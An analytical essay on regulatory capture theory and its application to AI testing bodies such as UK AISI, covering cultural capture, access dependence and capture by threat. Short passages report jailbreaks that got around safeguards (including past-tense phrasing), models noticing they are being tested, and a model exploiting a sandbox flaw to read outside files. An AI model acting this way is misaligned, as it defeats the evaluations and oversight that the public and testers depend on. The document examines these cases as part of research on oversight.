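Carpenter and Moss note in a footnote that a regulator wholly devoted to industry can still be only weakly captured, because they measure the strength of capture by the harm to the public rather than by the regulator's loyalty. For example, the director of a testing body might want only to please developers. Developers would want to avoid a hacking scandal, so they would want the testers to find serious cyber flaws quietly before launch and ignore everything else. If fixing those flaws prevents £130 million of harm, the public is still £80 million better off.

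Strong capture can also result from slight influence. If a body costs £50 million and prevents only £55 million of harm, one small favour to industry that costs the public £10 million is enough. Moss and Carpenter expect extensive influence and serious harm to correlate in practice, though far from perfectly.

The legal scholar Matthew Wansley goes further in *Virtuous Capture*, arguing that capture can be a virtue because lawmakers can sometimes get justified regulation past powerful opponents by strengthening interest groups that would profit from it. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, however, influence that moves regulation toward the public interest isn't capture.

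Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Most of their evidence comes from American agencies under several kinds of outside scrutiny. For example, courts can overturn an agency's decisions, and the agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. A testing body that privately decides how to word its findings on a model faces much less of this scrutiny, so it may be less resistant to capture than those agencies.

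### Entry barriers and corrosion

Stigler was mainly interested in entry-barrier capture. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, which makes rules or their enforcement weaker than the law or the public interest requires. An industry that wants corrosive capture is trying to get rid of regulation, whereas Stigler's airlines and truckers wanted to keep it.

Carpenter and Moss think most recent worries about capture concern corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the lenders they supervised. Banks have also picked their markets or legal form to come under the most lenient regulator. Carpenter and Moss present these as plausible cases but don't claim to have proved them.

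The change has a lot to do with what governments regulate. When Stigler wrote, many agencies each controlled entry or prices in one industry, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines. Since the 1970s governments have abolished many of those controls and expanded health, safety and environmental rules, which apply to many industries and mostly cost them money. Companies also find it easier to unite to oppose a cost they all bear than to support a barrier that helps some and hurts others.

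Companies still sometimes seek regulation to create entry barriers. Wallach notes that the tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, and he suspects that it wanted to hinder new competitors. Richard Posner argues in the 2014 collection that regulation has changed so much that people should perhaps stop using the term "capture", while Carpenter and Moss prefer to broaden its meaning.

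*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or too much emphasis on certain goals. The first two outcomes fit corrosive capture. The interviews are evidence of what experts fear, but they don't establish that these outcomes have occurred.

A testing body has no rules to weaken, so corrosion would appear in its choice of tests and its wording of results. In *Corralling Capture* (2013), the law professor David Engstrom thinks agencies are more vulnerable to capture when they decide individual cases than when they make general rules, because fewer outsiders can watch or take part. This is a reason to worry about testing bodies, which make most of their important decisions one model at a time.

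### What a claim of capture has to show

Carpenter and Moss set out three things that anybody alleging capture should show:

1. A model of the public interest that could be proved wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Action and intent by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

People who can show only one or two of these should be careful about what they claim. Accusers often skip the third and offer a motive instead, which is weak evidence because almost every regulated company has one.

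Even the earlier steps are difficult. Cary Coglianese notes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, that people can see lobbying but not its influence, because nobody can observe what a regulator would have done without it. He imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to impose billions of dollars in costs when it might have imposed tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the stricter rule but worse off than under no rule. If the stricter rule would have cost far more than it was worth, the public may have lost nothing.

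Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) lists reasons other than capture why policy may match an industry's wishes. Elected politicians may be representing voters who agree with the industry, or the public's interests may coincide with the industry's. In the same collection, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer find that American mine inspectors became stricter after widely reported disasters, and that political appointees affected enforcement independently of the industry's influence.

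Dependence on industry doesn't prove capture either. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, also writing in the collection, modeled regulation of a subject so complex that officials need the industry's knowledge. In his model, even a regulator who cares only about the public may end up with rules that favor companies, and those rules may still be better than a ban or no regulation. Wallach objects that McCarty assumes companies fully understand the harm they do to society. That assumption is especially doubtful in AI, where developers are still finding out what their models can do.

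Researchers of AI policy often use a lower standard of proof. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, including lobbying, contentious readings of the law and claims that regulation stifles innovation. They say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count is useful evidence that companies are trying to influence policy, which is part of Carpenter and Moss's third requirement. To prove capture, a researcher would still have to show that policy shifted against the public interest and that these efforts plausibly caused the shift.

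Carpenter and Moss think that, of the American cases, the Civil Aeronautics Board comes nearest to meeting all three requirements. Critics argued that more competition would serve the public interest, and Wallach reports a consensus that people gained from the cheaper, more open air travel that followed deregulation. Critics also argued that the board had used its powers to benefit the airlines. At a Senate hearing in 1975, Donald Baker of the Justice Department testified that regulatory agencies had generally been "influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate".

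Even here, Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof of the industry's role "remains elusive". Baker was talking about regulatory agencies in general and arguing for a change in the law. His testimony doesn't establish what the airlines did or whether the board would have decided differently without them. If a famous agency with decades of public records doesn't clearly meet the standard, a new testing body with confidential results is unlikely to meet it.

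### The baseline for a testing body

Engstrom argues that anyone worried about a captured agency should ask what would replace it. A testing body can be compared with at least three alternatives, and these comparisons lead to different verdicts.

Almost any competent body looks good compared with no testing at all. In the invented example, the weakly captured body is still worth £80 million a year. But the comparison is unrealistic, because developers would keep testing if the government stopped. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers have tied their own release decisions to internal limits on dangerous capabilities, and that European Union law requires the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them.

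**Developers testing themselves** is probably the closest thing in AI to Carpenter and Moss's baseline of no regulation. Suppose developers' own tests would prevent £60 million of the same harm at no public cost. The captured body then adds only £20 million, so capture is still weak, but close to strong.

The verdict therefore depends on how good developers' own testing is. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a study of OpenAI's safety policy, concludes that the public can't reliably depend on developers to regulate themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for its promises to share test results but 50% for outside replication of its safeguard tests, because the policy didn't require it. If self-testing is poor, even a heavily influenced government body may be an improvement.

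Suppose a body with legal powers would be worth £150 million a year, after accounting for its costs and any industry influence over it. An advisory body would be worth £200 million if it were free of influence, but is worth only £80 million with it. Capture is strong in this case because it makes the advisory body the worse choice. If the body with legal powers were worth £260 million, however, the government should have preferred it from the start. The advisory body's main fault would then be its design, and ending the influence over it wouldn't make it the best option.

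This comparison also shows that the definitions are ambiguous. Carpenter and Moss define weak capture by comparison with no regulation, but their definition of strong capture includes cases where a complete replacement would be better. A body worth £80 million fits both definitions if a replacement would be worth £150 million. Anyone who calls a testing body weakly or strongly captured should therefore say which alternative they are comparing it with.

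The alternative also has to be realistic. Engstrom warns that the pressures behind capture tend to affect agencies, legislatures and courts alike. Developers would have more reason to influence a testing body that could block a release, so comparing a real advisory body with an ideal regulator would make capture look stronger than it is.

### False reassurance

A test can do harm if people take more risks because of it. The calculations so far leave out this harm and assume that a bad test is merely less useful than a good one. After hearing that government scientists had examined a new model, a bank might deploy it with fewer checks of its own, or a minister might drop a plan for stricter laws.

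Suppose misplaced confidence in the captured body causes £30 million of extra harm a year. Its net benefit falls from £80 million to £50 million, which is £10 million less than developers' own tests would provide. Measured against that baseline, the capture has gone from weak to strong, even though the testers are finding as many flaws as before. Measured against no testing at all, it would stay weak until the extra harm exceeded £80 million.

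False reassurance begins when people read too much into a test result. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test but that people take as evidence of broader safety. A model may refuse harmful requests in short conversations and still behave badly in long ones or when given software tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world. In one example, people got around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

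Users also have to rely on the result. Dave and colleagues argue that users depend on published scores because they can't directly assess a model's abilities. In their simulation, the researchers assumed that users trust the scores, so the simulation doesn't show how much less cautious real customers become after a government test.

Olney wanted the railroad commission to reassure lawmakers, and valued it as "a sort of protection against hasty and crude legislation". Yew and Judge (2025) argue similarly in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' own evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques also serve as a means of legal influence. Government testing could reassure lawmakers in the same way even if every result were honest. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites earlier work by Araujo, Fort and Guest, who found that AI safety institutes need to cooperate closely with companies to get access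 to models, and that this cooperation reduces the desire for tougher enforcement.

False reassurance is capture only if developers deliberately cause it, for example by pressing testers to leave out how little time they had. If customers misread an honest report, the testers have a communication problem. Testing bodies can also make people more cautious. In November 2026, UK AISI's directors warned the prime minister about the limits of current safety methods, which is the opposite of what Olney hoped the railroad commission would do.

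### Disputes over intent and the public interest

The requirement to show intent could let real capture go unnoticed. Companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public, and a developer that refuses access can usually cite a respectable reason. Cultural capture is even harder to document, because officials may absorb an industry's outlook through ordinary contact.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some cases but believe false accusations are far more common. They apply the same standard to cultural capture, so a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit.

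This is a sensible rule for historians, who can wait for archives to open, but a government that runs a testing body has to act sooner, and most of the evidence of intent would be in developers' private records. Carpenter and Moss recognise that citizens and policymakers nearly always have to act on inconclusive evidence. Just as a company can audit its accounts without accusing anyone of theft, a government can reasonably guard against capture without proving that it has happened.

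Wallach's main objection is that the definition is "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. He notes that some contributors to the collection don't meet it. Susan Webb Yackee, for example, inferred capture at the US Department of Transportation from heavy and consistently successful industry participation, without explaining what policy would have served the public better. Businesses might have won because they had good arguments. Wallach suspects that the word "capture" appeals to people because it lets them question their opponents' motives while appearing scientific.

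His criticism damages loose uses of the idea more than it damages the definition. Anyone who applies Carpenter and Moss's standard has to explain what the public interest requires, and opponents can then dispute that explanation. Carpenter later proposed a more practical benchmark in an essay first published on RegBlog and republished by ProMarket. Researchers could take the public interest from laws Congress has passed, and ask whether industry has moved policy away from the purposes of those laws.

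Comparing an agency's current work with its original aims is a poor test of capture for UK AISI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that by early 2026 Parliament had not made evaluation of advanced models compulsory, and that the institute's mandate had shifted twice in 15 months. The comparison would show a change, but ministers made that change openly.

A testing body could supply part of the missing benchmark by publishing, before each test, what result it would consider alarming. If it relaxed that threshold after a developer complained, outsiders would have evidence of both a shift and an action that might have caused it. They would learn much less if the developer had helped choose a lenient threshold in the first place.

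## Cultural capture: Kwak's theory of identity, status and relationships

Carpenter and Moss's standard is hardest to apply when the officials who helped an industry believed they were helping the public. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter in their collection, is about American bank regulators who seem to have held that belief before the crisis of 2007–2009. For about two decades, federal agencies gave banks much of what they wanted. Four agencies cut the capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) that banks had to hold against complex products built from loans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, let the biggest investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

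In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed two rules that would override more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and most people who wrote their own instead of signing a form letter opposed the rules. The agency made some changes but kept the central idea.

### Smiley v. Citibank

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit cards, such as $15 for each month she missed the minimum payment. South Dakota, where Citibank based its card business, allowed the fees, but Smiley argued that California didn't. Federal law lets a national bank charge customers in any state the "interest" that its home state permits, so the case depended on whether a late fee is interest. In March 1995, while Smiley was appealing, the Comptroller proposed a rule defining late fees as interest, and he adopted it the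 following February.

In June 1996, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the bank in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* It accepted the Comptroller's definition as a reasonable reading of an unclear law and thought it irrelevant that lawsuits, including this one, had prompted the rule. More than 20 states had supported Smiley, and about 15 had supported the bank.

Other facts suggest that the Comptroller wasn't changing the rules to win a bank's case, even though it looks that way. California's highest court had ruled for Citibank before the Comptroller adopted the rule. Colorado's had read the law the same way, though New Jersey's had not. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency* (1996) also supported Citibank, so the view wasn't limited to one agency friendly to banks. Kwak accepts that the Comptroller may simply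 have been interpreting the law. There was also a respectable argument that the public would gain, because a bank that didn't have to follow fifty sets of fee rules might lend more cheaply.

Kwak is equally careful about deregulation in general, since a sensible policy can end badly. He finds some decisions hard to defend, such as when the Office of Thrift Supervision let the bank IndyMac backdate new capital so that it looked healthier than it was. But on most questions officials heard plausible arguments from both sides, and he wants to know why they so often preferred the banks'.

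People usually explain officials' decisions by self-interest or by considered beliefs about good policy. Kwak suggests that officials also respond to who is making the argument. If so, an industry can get what it wants from officials who never took a bribe or hoped for an industry job. He calls this cultural capture because it works through shared understandings that nobody states.

Kwak's three mechanisms, identity, status and relationships, can act alone or together. In a single meeting, a regulator may feel at ease with a bank's lawyer because they went to the same law school, look up to her because she earns several times as much, and want to stay on good terms because their children go to the same school.

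### Identity

People favour members of their own group even when the group has no real significance. In one experiment that Kwak cites, Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li sorted participants into such groups and had them divide money. Participants gave more to members of their own group, and were more likely to reward them and less likely to punish them. Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier found that trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees. The army had assigned trainees to platoons at random, so they hadn't chosen each other for being alike.

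The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton add that people get satisfaction from behaving as they think their group should. Kwak applies this to how an official sees her job. An official who wants ordinary people to be better off will probably like the argument that late fees make credit cheaper overall if she sees herself as a sophisticated steward of efficient markets. She will be more suspicious of it if she sees herself as a defender of ordinary people against big companies.

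Kwak's example from finance is a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive there introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the bureau. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator. This is only an anecdote, and regulators often station staff inside large banks, which gives them an obvious reason to feel at home there. But until the bureau opened, no federal agency's main job was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators for that reason.

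### Status

Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave people a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars". Participants believed their scores determined who became a star, though the choice was effectively random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Players offered more to the stars.

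This experiment tested generosity rather than belief, so it is not a close parallel to a regulator accepting a bank's view of risk. Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund's experiment on charitable giving is a closer one. Low-status participants tended to copy high-status participants who gave first, while high-status participants were less likely to copy low-status ones. Kwak also mentions a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others on public affairs, even though hunting turtles doesn't prepare someone for politics.

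Finance had several kinds of status. Bankers were rich, and films and novels had made them glamorous. At one point financial firms were hiring 40% of the Princeton students who went straight into work. Finance had also become a branch of applied mathematics, and some of its leading figures were Nobel laureates. When regulators considered letting banks set their capital with statistical models, some may not have understood the mathematics. The old rule treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everybody knew was wrong. Regulators had to choose between that rule and an untested method that famous economists supported.

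Listening to the economists was reasonable because, as Kwak grants, expert support can be a fair sign that a theory is correct. But agreeing with them also let regulators feel up to date, whether or not the models worked.

### Relationships

People care about the opinions of those who can see what they do and will meet them again. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that a supermarket cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers directly behind her, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared if their shifts rarely overlapped. In Steven Tadelis's trust game, participants cooperated less when their partners couldn't see what they had done. Pairs changed at random, so participants had little to gain from a good reputation, and those who cooperated more when observed were probably trying to avoid looking bad.

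Kwak gives the example of meetings that the US Treasury held for bloggers. One blogger, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote that he left feeling flattered and more sympathetic to the officials than before, and so had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak attended a later meeting, where the only material benefit was cookies. Here officials were softening their critics, so regulators can exert this kind of influence as well as be subject to it.

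Banks have the advantage because they meet regulators more often. Gary Gensler, then chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, estimated in 2011 that large institutions or corporations accounted for over 90% of the 475 meetings in the previous five months. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of hundreds of campaign groups, had taken part in the debate in Congress, but it couldn't attend as many meetings once the agencies began writing detailed rules. Stigler's point about small, well-organised groups therefore applies to friendship as well as money. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offer the more mundane explanation that regulators cooperate with companies to avoid conflict at work.

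### Complex issues and overstretched agencies

Kwak expects these influences to matter most where an issue is complex and the agency has few people to work on it. Officials who can't check a claim themselves have to decide how far to trust the person making it, and they fall back on signs such as a degree, a reputation or a familiar face. A company can encourage this by sending an agency more material than it can review, a tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture.

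Kwak also expects cultural capture to be stronger if officials resemble the industry's people and mix with them socially, or if the industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can admire. It should also matter more where bribery is difficult, since an industry that could buy decisions would have less need for personal relationships with officials.

People have always favoured their friends and admired the rich, so these habits can't by themselves explain why regulation changed when it did. Kwak replies that finance became more complex, lobbying grew, and the pay gap between banks and agencies widened. He also gives weight to other causes, including free-market economics and presidents who appointed officials already in favour of deregulation.

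### Cognitive capture and deep capture

In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter, writing about the US Federal Reserve, described "cognitive regulatory capture", in which officials end up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they regulate. The blog post *Buiter on the central banks* quotes his view that the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and the emergency interest rate cut of January 2008, which followed a fall in share prices, suggested Wall Street had co-opted the Fed. The rate cut is ambiguous evidence, because a central bank may cut rates to comfort investors or because it takes falling share prices as a warning about the economy.

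By April 2009 Buiter was less sure that money played no part. According to Naked Capitalism (2009), he still believed that many officials, perhaps most, were cognitively captured, but he no longer believed this of all of them. His term describes officials who have come to see the world as the industry does, while Kwak tries to explain how this happens.

Hanson and Yosifon's idea of "deep capture" is broader than Kwak's theory. In *The Situation* (2003), they start from the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character and underestimating their circumstances. They argue that interest groups can capture people's inner lives as well as their outward behaviour, and they apply this to the whole of society. If they are right, an investigator who looks only for corrupt individuals will miss most of the problem. But their idea is even harder to test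 than Kwak's, because it applies to everybody and so researchers would find few uncaptured people to use as a comparison.

### Honest persuasion and ideology

Industries are entitled to argue their case, and an official who changes her mind because the evidence is good has not been captured. Distinguishing persuasion from cultural capture would require knowing whether she would have given the same argument the same weight if it had come from a stranger or a critic.

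Kwak admits in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, that the hard part of writing the paper was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Some officials believed in free markets long before they met the banks they would regulate. Kwak's *Incentives and Ideology* (2014) finds that Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve, and the Treasury officials Larry Summers and Timothy Geithner shared a belief in light regulation.

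In 1998 another regulator, Brooksley Born, proposed to consider regulating derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset. According to one of Born's colleagues, Summers told her he had thirteen bankers in his office who said her proposal would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. The story is consistent with Summers relying on the bankers because he admired them, because they confirmed what he already thought, or because they knew the market.

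Ideology and cultural capture can also reinforce each other. Industry funds research and publicity that make a belief respectable, and officials adopt such a belief more easily when people they like already hold it. An official who wants to protect the public but keeps siding with banks may feel uncomfortable, and she can relieve the discomfort by deciding that free markets protect the public best.

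### The dispute over proof

Kwak doesn't claim to have proved that cultural capture caused deregulation. He thinks proof will be impossible in most cases, because people have several reasons for what they believe, and because cultural influences mostly strengthen beliefs that already have decent arguments behind them. Researchers can separate these reasons in a laboratory experiment, but not in an actual rulemaking. He still thinks governments should take the idea seriously, because guarding only against bribery leaves other kinds of influence unchecked.

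Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, offered what he called a smoking gun. The SEC had investigated Abacus, a mortgage investment that Goldman Sachs had put together. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue Goldman's senior executives, but others at the agency disagreed. Reid Muoio, who led the team on complex mortgage securities, described defendants in such cases in an email as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney warned in his own email that the agency might adopt the thinking of the people behind these investments and join the "Wall Street Elders".

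The emails are good evidence that Muoio sympathised with the people he was investigating, but weaker evidence that his sympathy changed the outcome. Kwak says he can't judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. He also points out that the phrase best fitted Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman employee whom the SEC did charge, so sympathy doesn't explain very well who escaped charges. The emails Kwak quotes also don't show that Goldman tried to win anybody's sympathy.

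Carpenter and Moss would consider that last gap decisive, because they require proof of intent for cultural capture, as for any other kind. They still call cultural capture increasingly relevant, and expect it to help weaken rules more often than to create barriers to entry.

Kwak agrees that cultural capture often falls short of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, so the disagreement is partly about a word, but it has practical consequences. One bank might invite regulators to its conferences to make them more lenient, while another invites them because it values their advice. If the regulators then go easy on both banks, the public suffers the same harm, but only the first bank has captured them under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Intent matters much more in deciding whether to blame a bank than in deciding whether to trust the regulators' work.

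Kwak's looser approach makes unfair accusations easier. Wallach notes that critics can dismiss anyone who defends an accused agency as the industry's tool, "whether knowing or unconscious". A charge of cultural capture is also harder to rebut than a charge of bribery, because an official can open her bank records but can't show that she would have held the same opinions with different friends.

AI testing bodies could collect better evidence of cultural capture than bank regulators can, because much of their work is judging records that others can judge again. Suppose 40 testers grade the same ten records of a model's behaviour for severity, and only half the testers see the developer's name. If those who see a familiar name grade more leniently, something other than the record has influenced them. That might be reasonable trust in a company with a good history, so the experiment should use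 questions to which that history is irrelevant, such as whether the model produced a working cyber-attack. A difference between the two groups' answers would support Kwak's theory but would not show what the developer intended.

### The Environmental Protection Agency

Identity should be able to set regulators against an industry as well as draw them toward it. Kwak's example is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which scholars often cite as an agency that industry hasn't captured. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Cynthia Farina suggest that people who apply to work there probably already have strong views about environmental regulation. They would then see standing up to polluters as part of their job. Some critics accuse environmental groups of having captured the agency.

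Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz doubt that belief matters so much, and think agency staff care more about their careers, the quality of their work and professional norms. On some issues the EPA hears regularly from large environmental organisations that come close to matching industry, whereas bank regulators before the crisis heard from few people who spoke for customers. This also weakens the comparison with banking, because the EPA's independence could come from its staff's sense of mission, organised outside pressure, or both.

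### What the theory predicts for AI testers

Kwak wrote about banks, but AI testing meets most of his conditions. The work is highly technical, developers have money and prestige, and testers often have the same training as the companies' researchers. Some of UK AISI's leaders used to work at those companies.

Kwak's theory suggests that testers will trust developers' safety staff because they identify with them as peers. If a company's safety researcher says that an alarming result came from a fault in the test, testers may accept this more readily than if the company's lawyer said it, even if the evidence is the same. Outsiders could look for this bias by checking the testers' records to see whether they reran tests with alarming results whenever a friendly researcher objected, but seldom reran tests with reassuring ones.

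The status of the engineers who build the models will probably lead testers to defer to them. Much of this deference would be reasonable, because the engineers know their own systems best. Cultural capture is a more likely explanation if testers also defer on questions where building a model gives no special knowledge, such as how much risk the public should bear.

Relationships should make testers reluctant to embarrass people they deal with every week, so they would write more bluntly about companies whose staff they have never met. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models can't cleanly test this, because the US government also has political reasons to be hard on Chinese companies. A fairer test would compare reports on the American developers that testers know best with reports on American newcomers.

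Unlike economic capture, cultural capture should persist even in testers who have nothing to gain or fear from a company, such as those who would never work for a developer and whose access is secure. Kwak also expects it to be harder to reverse. A self-interested official would change sides for a better offer, but people who adopt a group's ideas find it hard to tell where their opinions came from.

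The example of the EPA suggests the opposite prediction. If people become AI testers because they worry about AI, their mission may make them stricter. But developers' safety staff may have the same worry, and testers may see them as colleagues or as people whose work they have to check, depending on whether they identify more with the AI safety community or with public service. A shared mission could make testers strict about the dangers of AI but lenient about a particular company's efforts to control them. The warning that UK AISI's directors sent the prime minister in November 2026 fits the stricter prediction, but it was about safety methods in general. Criticising a company by name would be harder for them if they knew and liked its safety team.

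## Does dependence on developers for access soften the findings?

Testers need access to a developer's next model even if they have never taken a favour from the developer and don't especially admire its staff. Critics of voluntary testing think this dependence is enough to soften the findings, because a body that can lose access will learn to avoid results that would lead developers to withdraw it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes UK AISI as being in this position, because developers can stop cooperating at any time.

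Defenders of voluntary testing reply that developers also need the testers, who give them expert advice and an outside check that customers and ministers may believe. They add that a company that withdrew after a bad report would look as if it had something to hide. The two sides disagree about how much refusing access would hurt a developer, and whether testers would soften their findings before any developer had to refuse.

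### Capture by threat

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm buys silence with rewards. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) studied an interest group that uses only punishment. In their model, if nobody interferes, a policy maker's wish to be re-elected is enough to produce good policy in all circumstances. Once a group can harass the policy maker, good policy results only in some circumstances, so honest and able leaders may adopt bad policies.

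The group never has to carry out a threat that works, so a researcher who counted acts of retaliation might find none where the threat was most effective.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella's *Plata o Plomo?* (2006) models an interest group that can bribe officials as well as punish them. In the model, punishment makes public office less rewarding, so fewer able people want it. A testing body could lose good scientists in the same way if developers kept restricting its access in response to the scientists' bluntest reports.

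The model can be applied to AI testing by putting the testing body in the policy maker's place and treating a developer's refusal to share a new AI system as the harassment. The fit is imperfect because a harassed politician suffers personally, whereas much of the loss when a testing body loses access falls on the public, who get fewer warnings. This probably makes the pressure harder to resist, since an official can tell herself, perhaps correctly, that keeping quiet this time serves the public.

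### Weighing one adverse finding

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards. They will tell the developer whether or not they publish it. If they publish it, customers can protect themselves, which is worth £6 million to the public.

The testers expect to examine six more of the developer's models over the next two years. Each examination is worth £5 million to the public if they get the model before release, and £2 million if they have to wait for the launch. Losing early access would therefore cost the public 6 × £3 million, or £18 million.

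Let B be the public benefit of publishing, L the loss if the developer withdraws access, and p the chance that publishing makes it do so. A tester who cares only about the public will publish if

B ≥ pL

With B at £6 million and L at £18 million, she publishes as long as p is no more than a third. The answer changes with the seriousness of the finding:

| Public benefit of publishing | She publishes if the chance of losing access is |
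|---|---|
| £2 million | 11% or less |
| £6 million | 33% or less |
| £20 million | anything up to 100% |

The threat of losing access suppresses minor and moderate findings but not the most serious ones. An institute under pressure could publish one alarming report a year and cite it as proof of independence while withholding a dozen less serious ones. It could also compromise by publishing late or leaving out the model's name.

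The calculation has a flaw, and correcting it strengthens the case for publishing. Each future examination was worth £5 million only if the institute published what it found. If the institute would keep quiet about awkward results next time as well to protect its access, an examination might be worth only £3 million, and losing access would cost £6 million (6 × £1 million). Even the certainty of losing access wouldn't then outweigh the £6 million benefit of publishing.

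How likely a developer is to retaliate depends on what refusing access would cost it. Suppose refusing all six examinations would spare it embarrassment worth £10 million but cost it £15 million through lost security advice, reduced customer confidence and a higher risk of compulsory testing, so that a threat to refuse would be a bluff. If another government's testers could supply the same advice and endorsement, refusing might cost only £5 million, and the first institute would have to take the threat seriously.

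### What a developer loses by refusing

Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should want this kind of pressure to be harder to apply. Several things already make it harder for AI developers, though how much harder is unclear.

One reason for developers to grant access is the value of the testing itself. When OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the US institute test its models, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for this to happen "at the national level", as SC Media reported. What companies share is better evidence than their praise. In September 2025, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A company is unlikely to share such sensitive material unless it expects useful advice in return.

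A developer that refuses access also strengthens the case for compulsory testing, which the UK's AI minister has declined to rule out, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

Bad publicity may also deter developers from withholding access. When Anthropic kept a new model, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI in September 2026, the news came out within days. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report of concern in Whitehall and at the institute. But the story was news because Anthropic had cooperated before. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that nothing obliges anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses. A company that has never cooperated can refuse quietly, and one that does cooperate can give testers less time or a more restricted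 version without causing a scandal.

### What the agreements cover

The American agreements began as memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions without being legally binding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August 2024, described them as a framework for access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both before and after their release. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under agreements for pre-deployment evaluations and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

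Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI plan. So both the government and developers can change the terms.

UK AISI's access is deep but has been uneven. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous uses. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute had a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. The study looked partly at whether models notice they are being tested, which the chain of thought may reveal.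 Uneven access can therefore penalise the more open company, because testers have more chances to find something wrong with its models.

There seems to be no standard testing period. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives a range for outside evaluators from no time before release to more than 20 business days. In a short period, testers may be able to find a weakness but not work out how serious it is.

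The terms that matter most for softening, such as whether a developer may correct, delay or veto a draft, are the hardest to establish. The announcements state what the agreements are for but leave these terms out. Individual projects reveal a little more. For a joint inquiry in 2026 into an incident with one of Anthropic's models, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the two sides shared and discussed findings as they worked. Such discussions let a developer correct errors but also argue about wording.

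Developers sometimes report the results of outside testing themselves. In September 2025 UK AISI referred readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own blog posts about their joint work. Developers also describe outside testing in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment for a test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as "low severity". That may be right, but the company was judging the seriousness of an outsider's finding about its own product.

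### An adverse report on two partners

In 2024 the AI Security Institute announced that "basic jailbreaks", simple tricks for getting round safeguards, worked on the public models it had tested. It identified the model in an earlier pre-release test only as "a frontier model".

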